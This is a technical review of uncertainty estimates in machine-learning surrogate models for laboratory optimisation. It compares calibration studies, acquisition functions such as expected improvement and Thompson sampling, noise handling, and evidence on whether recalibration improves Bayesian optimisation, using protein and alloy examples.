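Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested seven methods on three protein datasets. These cover 8,733 variants of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, about 284,000 variants of a viral shell, and the heat stability of about 28,000 proteins from 13 species. They split the data both randomly and in ways that imitate real projects. In one such split, the networks learned from randomly mutated viral shells and were tested on designed ones.

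Five of the methods used the same type of neural network. Among these, an ensemble was often the most accurate but also one of the worst calibrated. A Gaussian process and a linear Bayesian model were often better calibrated. The ensemble's error bars included only the disagreement between its networks, so leaving out the noise may again explain some of its poor calibration.

The methods also differed in the width and coverage of their 95% intervals, and few did well on both. Variational inference on the last layer often gave narrow intervals that missed many outcomes. Evidential regression and the linear model often covered most outcomes, but with very wide intervals.

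Distribution shift damaged the error bars' ability to rank errors much more clearly than it damaged their calibration. On the bacterial protein and the viral shell, prediction error grew substantially with the shift, while miscalibration usually grew only slightly. But on the hardest splits, the rank correlation between error bars and errors was close to zero for most methods. The earlier example with the same error bar for every compound was also well calibrated but no use for ranking. A network with a variance output was among the best at ranking errors under mild shift but did poorly under strong shift, as expected of a method that estimates only noise.

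The researchers also replaced a simple encoding of the protein sequence with features from ESM-1b, a large network trained on millions of natural proteins. These features often improved predictions under strong shift but did not reliably improve the error bars. The ranking of errors improved in only 29 of 51 cases, with no clear relation to the amount of shift.

Other protein studies favour ensembles. Greenman and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gruver and colleagues, in which ensembles often performed better under distribution shift than other models. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, which combines laboratory work with simulated searches for better proteins, also found that ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates than typical Gaussian processes. Because the studies disagree, a laboratory has good reason to test both methods on its own protein.

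### How assay noise limits the scores

The AstraZeneca data show how much of the error no model could remove. For each assay, the company has measured a control compound far more often than any other. The standard deviation of that compound's readings ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 across assays, on the logarithmic scale. On the noisiest assay, a model that predicted every true value exactly would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.36 on single readings.

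Noise also makes good uncertainty estimates look worse. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.1 for one compound and 0.3 for another, and its error bars correctly reflect this. Without noise, the compound with the wider error bar would have the larger error about 80% of the time. With a noise standard deviation of 0.31, as measured on one of the project assays, this would fall to 59%, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance. A low rank correlation on assay data is therefore weak evidence that a method can't identify which compounds its model predicts poorly. The effect of noise is harder to assess for public datasets, which combine readings from many assays and may have no common control compound.

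Svensson and colleagues also used repeated measurements to test the predicted noise directly on two assays. For every test compound with at least three differing readings (712 compounds on one assay and 1,712 on the other), they compared the spread of the readings with the predicted noise. They found no relation, even though the predicted noise was well calibrated against the prediction errors. The networks did predict more noise on the assay whose control compound was noisier, but their noise estimates also changed with more training data, which shouldn't happen if the estimates measure only assay noise.

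The lack of a relation between predicted noise and measured variance is partly due to the test. Variances calculated from a few readings are very imprecise, so even correct predictions would correlate only weakly with them. If the noise is about the same for every compound, there is also little variation to predict. Pooling compounds with similar predicted noise would be a better test.

The training data may also have made the task harder. Svensson and colleagues replaced repeated readings with their median before training, a common practice in the field. A median is less noisy than a single reading, but the training data don't identify which values are medians. They suggest training on the individual readings instead, which a laboratory can do only if it has kept them.

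## Choosing the next experiment from an uncertain prediction

The previous section tested error bars against existing measurements. In a search, error bars also help decide which measurements the laboratory makes, because the acquisition function uses them to score each candidate. The three popular acquisition functions below all need the epistemic variance alone, but many networks return a single error bar that also includes noise.

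In the formulas, higher values are better, μ is the predicted mean, v is the epistemic variance and s is the noise variance.

### Three ways to score a candidate

The upper confidence bound is

μ + κ√v

where the scientist chooses κ, often about 2. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula for κ that keeps the true value within κ√v of the predicted mean at every input, with high probability. Testing the candidate with the highest bound is then useful either way. The candidate may really be that good, and if it isn't, the new reading narrows its error bar and lowers its score. This reasoning fails for noise, because no reading makes the noise smaller.

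Expected improvement compares each candidate with the incumbent, the best one found so far. If the incumbent's value is f⁺, the score is the average of f − f⁺ over the plausible true values f, counting anything worse than the incumbent as zero. For a Gaussian prediction, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

(μ − f⁺)Φ(z) + √v φ(z), with z = (μ − f⁺)/√v

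where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The improvement is in the true value, so the variance in the formula is again v.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible function from the posterior and tests the candidate where that function is highest. Each candidate's chance of being picked is therefore the model's probability that it is the best one. A simple version for a deep ensemble picks one network at random and tests the candidate with that network's highest prediction. The sampled function represents the true relation, so the scientist shouldn't add noise to it.

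### Materials A and B under each rule

Materials A and B from the first section both have a predicted mean of 10 and a total variance of 4.03, of which 0.03 is epistemic for A and 2.67 for B. Suppose the best material so far has a precisely known value of 11. The table shows the result of applying each rule with the total variance and with the epistemic variance. In the last row, Thompson sampling picks the existing best material the rest of the time.

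| | A, total | B, total | A, epistemic | B, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Expected improvement | 0.40 | 0.40 | almost 0 | 0.27 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 26% | 26% | almost 0 | 27% |

For B with the epistemic variance, √v is 1.63 and z is −1/1.63 = −0.61. Then Φ(z) is 0.27 and φ(z) is 0.33, so the expected improvement is −0.27 + 1.63 × 0.33 = 0.27. For A, √v is only 0.16, so a true value above 11 would be six standard deviations from the mean.

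Using the total variance counts noise as ignorance, so the loop also repeats its mistake and keeps choosing experiments in noisy regions. Suppose the laboratory measures A and B once each and both readings are 10. B's total variance falls to 2.26, and its expected improvement falls from 0.40 to 0.23. A's total variance stays at 4.03, so its score stays at 0.40 and the loop picks A again. As long as the readings of A average about 10, the loop will keep returning to A until another candidate scores above 0.40.

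### Optima that are too noisy to use

Even with the correct variance, the upper confidence bound still somewhat favors noisy inputs. When Makarova and colleagues ran it on a test function with three equally high peaks and a different noise level at each, it sampled the noisiest peak the most. This is probably because the error bar shrinks more slowly at a noisy peak, which keeps the score high for longer. By the update formula from the first section, reducing an epistemic variance of 2.67 to 0.1 takes about 13 readings if the noise variance is 1.36, but about 39 if it is 4.

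Those extra readings may be worthwhile if only the average performance matters. But a manufacturer may prefer a slightly weaker alloy that comes out the same every time. Makarova and colleagues therefore maximise

f(x) − α s(x)

where α sets how much the user dislikes noise. With α = 0.5 and a true value of 10 for both materials, A would score 8.0 and B would score 9.3. The noise variance is unknown at first, so the method takes several readings at each chosen input and fits a second Gaussian process to their variances. The acquisition function is the upper confidence bound on f minus α times the lower confidence bound on s. An input with unknown noise can therefore get a high score because it might turn out to be quiet.

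They tested this method on a simulation, built from real measurements, of a Swiss X-ray laser with four settings to tune. Compared with the ordinary upper confidence bound, the method found settings with far less noise and only slightly lower pulse energy. The ordinary method also sometimes failed to try the settings with the highest energy.

The scientist has to choose α with care, because the preferred material can depend on the units. Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the noise variance by 100, so α has to be divided by 10 to keep the same preference.

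Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, penalise noise by changing expected improvement (EI) in one of two ways:

- β EI − (1 − β)√s
- EI × (1 − γ√s / √(v + γ²s))

The first subtracts a share of the noise, and β sets the balance. The second shrinks the score where the noise is large compared with the epistemic uncertainty. With γ = 1, it multiplies B's score by 0.42 and A's by 0.003. The paper is unclear about which variance to use for v. It describes v/s as the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, but its formula for the predictive variance includes the noise. If v included the noise, the multiplier at γ = 1 could never fall below 0.29, and A's score would shrink much less.

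On two test functions and on soil phosphorus data, both scores did better than methods that assume constant noise. On a dataset of 642 molecules, where the noise was small compared with the differences between molecules, they found molecules with only marginally less noise.

Noise can also be an advantage. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of perovskite solar cells, where nominally identical syntheses produce very different results. If repeating a synthesis is cheap, a laboratory can make many specimens and keep the best. If the true means of A and B are both 10, the best of ten specimens would average 13.1 for A and 11.8 for B. Expected improvement should then use the total variance, because the laboratory benefits from a single good specimen. This works only if the variation is in the specimens themselves, since an instrument error doesn't make a better solar cell.

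### The highest reading is a biased incumbent

In the example with A and B, the laboratory knew the value of its best material. Usually a laboratory has only noisy readings, and the highest is probably high partly by luck. Suppose 20 materials all have a true value of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 20 single readings then averages about 13.7. Using 13.7 as f⁺ instead of 10 lowers B's expected improvement from 0.65 to 0.006. Candidates with wide error bars lose the smallest share of their expected improvement, so this error shifts the search towards unfamiliar candidates.

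*Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three choices of f⁺: the highest predicted mean anywhere, the highest predicted mean among the tested candidates, and the highest reading. With either predicted mean, they proved that the average regret per experiment shrinks to zero as the search goes on. With the highest reading, they proved only that either this happens or a different regret measure, based on the noisy readings, shrinks quickly. The proofs assume constant noise and a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, so they don't cover neural networks.

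A predicted mean can also be a poor incumbent when there is a lot of noise. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that it often made the search cluster its experiments and explore too little. Their alternative, noisy expected improvement, averages over what the incumbent's value might be:

1. Draw a plausible set of true values for all the tested candidates.
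2. Treat these values as exact, use the best one as f⁺, and compute the ordinary expected improvement of every candidate.
3. Repeat with new draws and average the scores.

Step 2 leaves no uncertainty about a tested candidate, so the candidate's score is always zero. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) notes the criticism that this makes the method explore too much. The zero score also prevents the method from ever repeating a measurement, which is sometimes the best use of an experiment.

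### Repeating a measurement or trying a new input

One reading lowers a candidate's epistemic variance v by v²/(v + s), where s is the noise variance. For B, the first reading removes 1.77 and the second only 0.36. After measuring B once, a laboratory that wants to learn as much as possible should next measure an untested candidate with the same v and s that B had at the start, if it has one. But if the untested candidate's noise variance is 20, a reading would remove only 0.31, so repeating B would be slightly better.

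This calculation leaves out what the laboratory would learn about similar candidates from a measurement. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, include that information by choosing the input that most reduces the average epistemic variance over all inputs. They prove that repeating a measurement is best whenever the noise at every possible input is above a threshold that depends on the measurements so far. In one example, two noise curves are equal at all five tested inputs but differ elsewhere, and the best sixth measurement is a repeat with one curve and a new input with the other. The choice can therefore depend on noise levels at untested inputs, which the laboratory has to predict.

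Binois and colleagues also look several experiments ahead, because the laboratory can repeat a new input later. Repeats also reduce the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process, which grows with the cube of the number of distinct inputs. Fitting 1,000 readings at 100 inputs takes about a thousandth of the computation of fitting 1,000 readings at 1,000 different inputs.

Their criterion gives every input equal importance, but measuring a poor material precisely does little to help find the best one. In such a search, Makarova and colleagues repeat every test the same number of times. Dai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design*, make the number of repeats proportional to the noise variance, rounded up. Their theory suggests 3 readings for the noisiest condition if the laboratory can run 16 tests per round, and 9 if it can run 100.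 If A were the noisiest material, it would get 9 readings in a round of 100 tests, and B would get 4. To avoid wasting many readings on a poor candidate, they limit the repeats per condition in the first half of the search.

Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, decide how many times to repeat each candidate as the readings come in. They stop once the upper bound on its noise-penalised value falls below the lower bound for the best candidate so far. They tested this on choosing settings for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and the same settings can give very different results. The method did best overall. A fixed number of repeats was harder to choose, since 20 runs worked better than 2 on one group of tasks and worse on another. Laboratory noise may behave differently, but a material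 that is clearly worse than the current best after two readings is rarely worth measuring another eight times.

### Learning the function or finding its maximum

A laboratory may want an accurate surrogate for many future uses rather than one excellent material. It can then choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain, meaning the amount by which the reading should reduce uncertainty about the model. Houlsby and colleagues proposed a practical form of this score in 2011, the BALD score from an earlier section. It is the entropy of the predicted reading minus the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.) For a Gaussian prediction with a known noise variance, the difference is

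½ ln(1 + v/s)

This gives 0.003 nats for A and 0.54 for B. Computing the score requires both variances, correctly labeled. If a model swapped the two parts of A's variance, A would score 2.5 nats and look far more informative than B. A test that can't reveal anything about the model, such as the room-temperature test of the coating in an earlier section, scores zero.

The formula for information gain doesn't include the predicted mean, so a material with B's variances and a predicted value of 2 would also score 0.54 nats, although it has almost no chance of exceeding 11. Information gain is therefore a poor rule for finding a maximum, just as expected improvement is a poor rule for learning the whole function.

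Information about the parameters may not be what the laboratory needs either. In mechanics, the parameters are often the goal, and Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, describe choosing experiments that reveal the most about quantities such as tissue stiffness. A neural network's weights have no such physical meaning, and measuring a very unusual compound may reveal a lot about them without improving the prediction for any compound the laboratory would make.

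Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed a prediction-oriented version in 2023. The scientist first specifies the candidates of interest. The score is then the information that a reading at x would give about a reading at one of these targets, averaged over the targets. For Gaussians, the information about one target is

−½ ln(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two readings. Suppose a bizarre compound has ten times B's epistemic variance but no correlation with the targets. It scores 1.5 nats for information about the parameters and zero for information about the targets. If B's true value has a correlation of 0.9 with that of a target with the same variances, B scores 0.22 nats.

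Entropy search applies the same idea to finding the maximum. It chooses the reading that should most reduce uncertainty about where the maximum is, how high it is, or both. This can mean testing a candidate that is unlikely to be good, if the result helps to rule out a whole region. The calculation is slow because it requires simulating many functions and finding the maximum of each. *α-PFN* (2026) trains a prior-data fitted network to predict the expected reduction in uncertainty directly. The network found optima about as well as existing versions of entropy search and was more than 50 times faster in some cases. Its training functions came from Gaussian processes, so it inherits their assumptions.

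### Batches need joint predictions

Many laboratories run experiments in parallel, for instance on a plate with 96 wells. Testing the 96 candidates that score highest individually is usually wasteful, because many may be nearly identical. Suppose an ensemble of three networks predicts these values for candidates E, F and G.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate E | 8 | 10 | 12 |
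| Candidate F | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Candidate G | 10 | 12 | 8 |

All three candidates have a mean of 10 and an epistemic variance of 2.67, so their separate error bars are identical. If each network is equally likely to be right and the best value so far is 11, each candidate alone has an expected improvement of 0.33. Testing E and F together still gives 0.33, because both beat 11 only if network 3 is right. Testing E and G gives 0.67, because one of them beats 11 if either network 2 or network 3 is right. To find the better pair, the laboratory needs a joint prediction, which describes how the candidates' true values vary together.

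Software can use expected improvement to build a batch one candidate at a time. After choosing the first candidate, it draws plausible results for it from the joint prediction, computes the other candidates' scores for each draw, and averages each candidate's scores over the draws. If the first candidate is E, F is good in the same draws as E, so F's score falls to zero while G keeps its 0.33. Letham and colleagues treated pending experiments and noisy past ones the same way, and used the method for dozens of optimisations at Facebook.

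Thompson sampling needs joint predictions even for a single experiment. Suppose a million candidates all have B's error bar and the software draws each value independently. The highest draw would be about 18, and chance would decide the winner. Drawing a whole function instead gives similar candidates similar values. To choose a batch, the scientist draws a new function for each experiment in it. Dai and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because this is simple.

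Only some of the networks in this report provide joint predictions. Each member of an ensemble predicts every candidate, so the covariance of two candidates can be computed directly from the members' predictions. But a small ensemble provides few distinct functions, so Thompson sampling with five networks can pick at most five different candidates for the 96 wells. A Bayesian network provides one function per weight sample. Monte Carlo dropout also provides joint predictions if the software switches off the same units for all candidates within a pass. The last-layer Laplace approximation gives the covariance as h(x)ᵀ C h(x′).

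Evidential networks and conformal intervals give each candidate a separate error bar with no covariance. A prior-data fitted network also usually predicts each candidate separately, but the scientist can add an imaginary reading for one candidate to the table and see how the prediction for another changes. Without covariance or a check like this, the software can't determine whether two promising compounds are likely to succeed or fail together.

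## Whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better optima

The acquisition functions in the previous section all depend on the surrogate's error bars, so better error bars should help a laboratory find better materials. The experimental evidence is mixed. The usual measure of success is regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the best one the search found. Some groups lowered regret by recalibrating the surrogate during the search, but a study with a thousand runs per surrogate found that recalibration generally didn't help. Many of these experiments minimise a mathematical test function, so lower values are better below unless otherwise stated.

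### A search that recalibration rescued

Deshpande and Kuleshov give the clearest example of how recalibration can help. They minimised the Forrester function, a standard test curve with one input, starting from three measurements. None of the three fell between 0.6 and 0.9, the region that contains the global minimum. The Gaussian process had very narrow error bars there, so the search never tested that region and stayed at a local minimum near 0.2. Recalibration detected that the error bars were too narrow and widened them. The search then tested that region straight away and found the global minimum.

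Over five runs on this function, the average minimum found was −4.98 with recalibration and −0.99 without (the true minimum is about −6.02). Recalibration also improved the result on the two-input Ackley function, from 12.4 to 6.0, and on the ten-input Alpine function, from 15.5 to 12.5. When tuning an image classifier's settings, the search with recalibration reached a lower error in about half as many steps, but recalibration made no difference on a second image dataset.

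With only five runs, recalibration would have a 19% chance of winning at least four even if it had no effect. The paper's scoring also favours recalibration, because it counts a run as a win for recalibration when both searches find the same minimum. In one setting, both versions got the worst possible score for speed, and the paper records a 100% win rate for recalibration.

The benefit also depended on how many measurements the search started with. The speed score in this table is the area under the curve of the best value found so far, so a lower score means a faster search.

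| Starting measurements | Runs won by recalibration | Speed score, recalibrated | Speed score, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0.281 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 40% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.082 |

With seven or ten starting measurements, the benefit had essentially gone.

### Online recalibration, conformal sets and real alloys

Deshpande and colleagues tested their online method, which updates the correction after every reading, on four functions with five runs each. On the Ackley function with ten inputs, the average minimum fell from 14.6 to 10.9. The standard errors were 0.6 and 2.3, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 and could be chance. The result was much clearer on the six-hump camel function, where the average minimum fell from −0.38 to −1.03, essentially the global minimum. The gains on the other two functions were smaller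 than their standard errors.

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson applied conformal prediction to Bayesian optimisation in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023). But coverage alone doesn't determine which candidate to test, so an optimiser also needs a rule for choosing a candidate from the conformal intervals. Intervals of equal width add nothing to a ranking, and an upper confidence bound couldn't choose between several candidates whose weighted intervals are infinite.

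The evidence from real materials comes from Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation affects predictor selection and its calibration improves materials optimization*. They replayed searches on existing data about how long 542 nickel-based, 173 iron-based and 88 titanium-based alloys last under load at high temperature. Each search started with the shortest-lived alloys and used expected improvement to pick one more at a time until it reached the longest-lived. They tested three surrogates (neural networks, support vector regression and boosted decision trees) on each of the three alloy families, which makes nine cases. In each case, they compared the spread of 200 resampled models with the same spread multiplied by a constant that they refitted at every step.

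They report that calibration helped in eight of the nine cases, but only five of those are clear improvements. In two of the others, the calibrated and uncalibrated searches made identical progress, and in the third the calibrated search was ahead only at first. The calibrated searches also had more data, because they set the constant with a fifth of the alloys, which the uncalibrated searches never used. For titanium, this was about 18 alloys, while the search itself started with about 7. A laboratory with 18 extra measurements might do better to train on them than calibrate with them.

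The same experiments give little reason to choose a surrogate by its calibration. On the iron-based alloys, the better-calibrated models found the best alloy sooner. On the other two datasets the order was reversed, and the neural network did best on titanium even though it was by far the worst calibrated.

### What one correction for every candidate can change

Jiang and colleagues multiply every error bar by the same constant. Applying a single relabelling curve to Gaussian predictions has much the same effect. Whether this rescaling changes the search depends on the acquisition function.

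With the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, doubling every σ is the same as doubling κ, so recalibrating σ by a constant factor is an indirect way of setting how much the search explores. Another acquisition function, the probability of improvement, ranks candidates by their chance of beating the best value so far, f⁺. It depends only on (μ − f⁺)/σ, so multiplying every σ by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. With expected improvement, the top-ranked candidate can change, as the table shows for two candidates when higher is better and the best value so far is 10. Candidate H has a predicted mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and candidate J has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2.

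| | H | J | H, error bar halved | J, error bar halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) | 11.2 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Expected improvement | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Probability of improvement | 66% | 31% | 79% | 16% |

If the surrogate's error bars are half as wide as they should be, expected improvement picks the safe candidate H instead of J.

Deshpande and Kuleshov used the probability of improvement on seven further test functions and report that recalibration won four out of five runs on four of the functions. In principle, recalibrating with a single increasing curve couldn't have changed any choice in those searches. The differences may have come from chance, from counting ties as wins, or from how the software applied the recalibration.

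Even with a perfectly calibrated surrogate, a search can fail to explore. If every candidate has the same error bar, as in the earlier melting-point example, the upper confidence bound and expected improvement both pick the candidate with the highest predicted mean.

### A thousand searches per surrogate

Foldager and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used ten test functions for each number of inputs from one to ten, and each surrogate searched every function ten times. Every search began with 10 noisy measurements and added 90 more, chosen by expected improvement. To measure calibration separately, they trained each surrogate on 100 random points and compared its predictions with 1,000 new measurements. One of the surrogates was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

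| Surrogate | Final regret | Calibration error | Correlation between the two | Final regret with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.0316 | 0.005 | −0.04 | 0.0396 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.5614 | 0.089 | −0.23 | 0.5858 |

Across all the surrogates, the correlation between calibration error and regret was 0.28, so poorly calibrated models tended to do worse. Within each type the correlation was close to zero, except for mean-field networks, where it was negative. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. The mean-field networks had both the worst calibration and the highest regret, higher than the 0.30 from choosing experiments at random, so combining them with three groups of well-calibrated,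 successful searches creates a positive correlation.

The published averages and spreads are enough to check this explanation. Combining all four groups gives a correlation of about 0.27, close to the reported value, but excluding the mean-field networks lowers it to about −0.01.

However, a correlation near zero within a group doesn't prove that calibration is irrelevant. The Gaussian processes and ensembles were nearly always well calibrated and usually came very close to the optimum within 100 measurements, so neither calibration nor search performance varied enough to make a link between them easy to detect. Foldager and colleagues also measured calibration at random points, while a search depends mostly on the error bars of the few candidates that might be best. They suggest that Bayesian optimisation needs a different measure of calibration.

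In their second experiment, they changed the error bars directly by multiplying every standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the search. A constant above 1 gave the best calibration for every surrogate, so all of them were somewhat overconfident to begin with. Yet Gaussian processes and ensembles had their lowest regret with the error bars unchanged. Small changes had little effect on regret, but it rose quickly once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. For the same calibration error, error bars that were too narrow generally raised regret less than ones that were too wide, probably because very wide error bars make expected improvement behave more like random search.

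### Why a few readings can't fix good error bars

Recalibrating inside the loop lowered the calibration error of all four surrogates but didn't meaningfully lower their final regret. In a second task, tuning a network that recognises handwritten digits, recalibration made calibration worse on a large test set. Calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.041 for Gaussian processes and from 0.052 to 0.064 for ensembles.

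Foldager and colleagues blame the small samples. If a model is perfect, the share of n independent readings that fall below its predicted quantile at level p has a variance of

p(1 − p) / n

The calibration error is the average squared gap between this share and p, so with n readings even a perfect model has an expected error of p(1 − p)/n, averaged over the levels. For the 20 evenly spaced levels in the study, that is about 0.16/n, or 0.016 with ten readings. The Gaussian process had an error of 0.017 after a real search, measured on 1,000 readings. Ten readings therefore couldn't distinguish it from a perfect model, and a correction fitted to them could easily make good error bars worse. Reducing the random error in the coverage curve tenfold takes a hundred times as many readings. Readings from a search also aren't independent, which probably makes the problem worse.

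Large errors in the width of error bars are easier to detect. If the prediction errors are Gaussian, ten independent readings determine a single scaling constant to within about 22%, which is enough to detect error bars half as wide as they should be. This may explain most of the disagreement between the two groups. On the Forrester function with three starting measurements, the Gaussian process was so overconfident that even a rough correction helped. Foldager's searches all began with ten measurements, and when Deshpande and Kuleshov started with ten on the Forrester function, they found no benefit either.

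### Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks as surrogates

Changing the surrogate had a much larger effect on regret than recalibrating it. But researchers disagree about which surrogate is best, especially about deep ensembles. In Foldager's experiments, deep ensembles came close to Gaussian processes, but they did relatively poorly when Li and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with several kinds of neural network.

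| | Foldager and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main test problems | 1 to 10 inputs, one objective | 2 to 30 inputs, one to three objectives |
| Experiments chosen per round | 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Runs per problem | 10 | 10 |
| Approximation for Bayesian networks | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and others |

The last row resolves an apparent contradiction. The "Bayesian neural network" that lost to random search in the first study used the mean-field approximation, which an earlier section showed can be badly wrong about combinations of weights. Li and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was generally the best approximation for networks with a distribution over every weight. It performed about as well as a Gaussian process on many standard test functions, and better on the ten-input Ackley function.

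The disagreement about ensembles is harder to explain. Li and colleagues used five networks, each trained on a random 80% of the measurements. They found that with fewer measurements, the networks had more similar weights, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty could fall as the data shrank. In a test with 200 inputs and 2,000 to 3,000 measurements, ensembles did much better. But Foldager's ensembles did well with 100 measurements or fewer, so a lack of data can't fully explain the disagreement.

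Li and colleagues also varied the number of networks and the number of experiments per round, but neither changed the overall results much. The choice of problems is a more likely cause of the difference between the two studies. Two of the functions on which Li's ensembles clearly fell behind had two objectives, while Foldager's functions had only one. Holding back a fifth of a small dataset from each network may also have hurt the ensembles. These explanations are guesses, because neither study varied these factors one at a time in the other's set-up.

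Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, describe ensembles as only marginally worse than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They cite Li and colleagues for this, although Li and colleagues judged ensembles more harshly. In their main experiments, the surrogate instead learns a person's preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes. An ensemble of eight networks beat a Gaussian process on this task, even without a built-in rule that more of a good thing is never worse. The models with better uncertainty scores also had lower regret. But this compares different types of model, as Foldager's overall correlation did, and the score depends on the accuracy of the predictions as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

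Li and colleagues found that no surrogate was best on every problem. Bayesian neural networks clearly outperformed Gaussian processes at planning pest control, while Gaussian processes did best at steering a simulated lunar lander and setting up mobile phone masts. Gaussian processes did poorly on problems with very many inputs, where infinitely wide networks were consistently the best. Tuning the design of a Bayesian neural network made a large difference on the pest control problem and almost none on the phone masts. The tuning ran three complete searches for each of 200 designs, which no laboratory could do with real experiments.

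Another of their experiments helps show whether the error bars matter, using hybrid surrogates that took the predicted mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. On problems with few inputs, the Gaussian process worked best when its own mean and uncertainty were kept together. With more inputs, the best combination was the mean from a Bayesian network and the uncertainty from a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's weakness was therefore usually its predicted mean, which recalibrating its error bars wouldn't improve. The exception was a problem with over 6,000 inputs, where the infinitely wide network gave both a better mean and better uncertainty.

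### Pretrained surrogates, and a search without error bars

Prior-data fitted networks avoid training a new surrogate after every experiment. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier results with TabPFN in Bayesian optimisation as promising. They tested TabPFNv2 in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidates by recombining and altering the best ones. The surrogate screens new candidates before the expensive tests.

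The first comparison covered predictions on 29 functions, each with 10, 30 and 100 inputs, for a total of 87 cases. The Gaussian process had a significantly lower error than TabPFN in 40 cases and a higher one in 37. TabPFN ranked the candidates significantly better in 52 cases and worse in 33. A better ranking should help an algorithm that only has to choose which candidates to keep. In the searches, however, the benefit depended on the problem, and TabPFN didn't consistently beat older surrogates.

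Koratikere and Leifsson (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization*, do without uncertainty estimates altogether. Each round of their method works like this:

1. Generate many candidates by altering the best design found so far.
2. Keep a subset that is well spread out.
3. Test the candidates in this subset with the best predictions from a single ordinary network.
4. Double the size of the alterations after three successful rounds in a row, or halve it after a longer run of failures.

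On problems with 10 to 102 inputs, the method found better values than the best of four established algorithms in most cases, with 40% to 60% fewer evaluations. So a search can explore successfully without error bars, at least when it has many inputs and exact evaluations. The method assumes no noise. With noisy readings, a lucky result could become the "best design" in step 1 and count as a success in step 4, and nothing in the network's output would indicate that the measurement was worth repeating.

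*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) addresses noise in local search, which improves a design in small steps without an acquisition function. When a network only proposed steps, and the true function had to confirm them, the number of problems solved to high accuracy rose from 67 to 84 out of 117. When the network's slope replaced the measured slope, the number fell to 65. Across ten noise levels, Bian and Xie found no threshold at which noise made the network useless. The underlying search method limited the gain because it stopped early. In a noisy inventory simulation, repairing the test for accepting a step saved 10.40 cost units, and adding the network saved nothing. Established software without a neural network solved 103 of the 117 problems, so these gains came from improving a fairly weak method.

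### When calibration should matter

Calibration should matter most when the budget is small and the surrogate is badly overconfident. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments may use them all before it tests a region that it wrongly ruled out at the start, while a search with hundreds of experiments has more chances to recover. But a small budget also makes the correction imprecise, so it is sensible to correct a large error with one constant and leave small errors alone.

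Noise complicates this, because recalibration uses noisy readings, while the acquisition function needs uncertainty about the true value. Suppose a surrogate correctly gives a candidate an epistemic variance of 0.1 but predicts a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. The total variance should be 4.1 instead of 1.1, so recalibration multiplies every error bar by about 1.9. Applying this factor to the epistemic error bar too makes a correct estimate almost twice as wide, and the search explores too much. If the noise is roughly the same everywhere, Foldager and colleagues suggest using part of the budget to measure it. The laboratory can then correct the noise and epistemic variances separately.

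With many inputs, the predicted mean is often a bigger problem than the uncertainty estimate, as the hybrid surrogates showed. A laboratory with 100 adjustable settings would probably gain more from a better network or a better description of its samples than from recalibration.

Errors in the uncertainty estimates matter more when they vary across inputs than when they are uniform, because they change which candidates rank highest under any of these acquisition functions. Suppose the error bars are correct for familiar alloys and four times too narrow for a new family, which makes up a tenth of the held-out data. Multiplying every error bar by the best single constant, √(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16) or about 1.6, makes the familiar alloys' error bars 60% too wide and leaves the new family's 2.5 times too narrow. The average calibration improves, but the search may still never test the new family.

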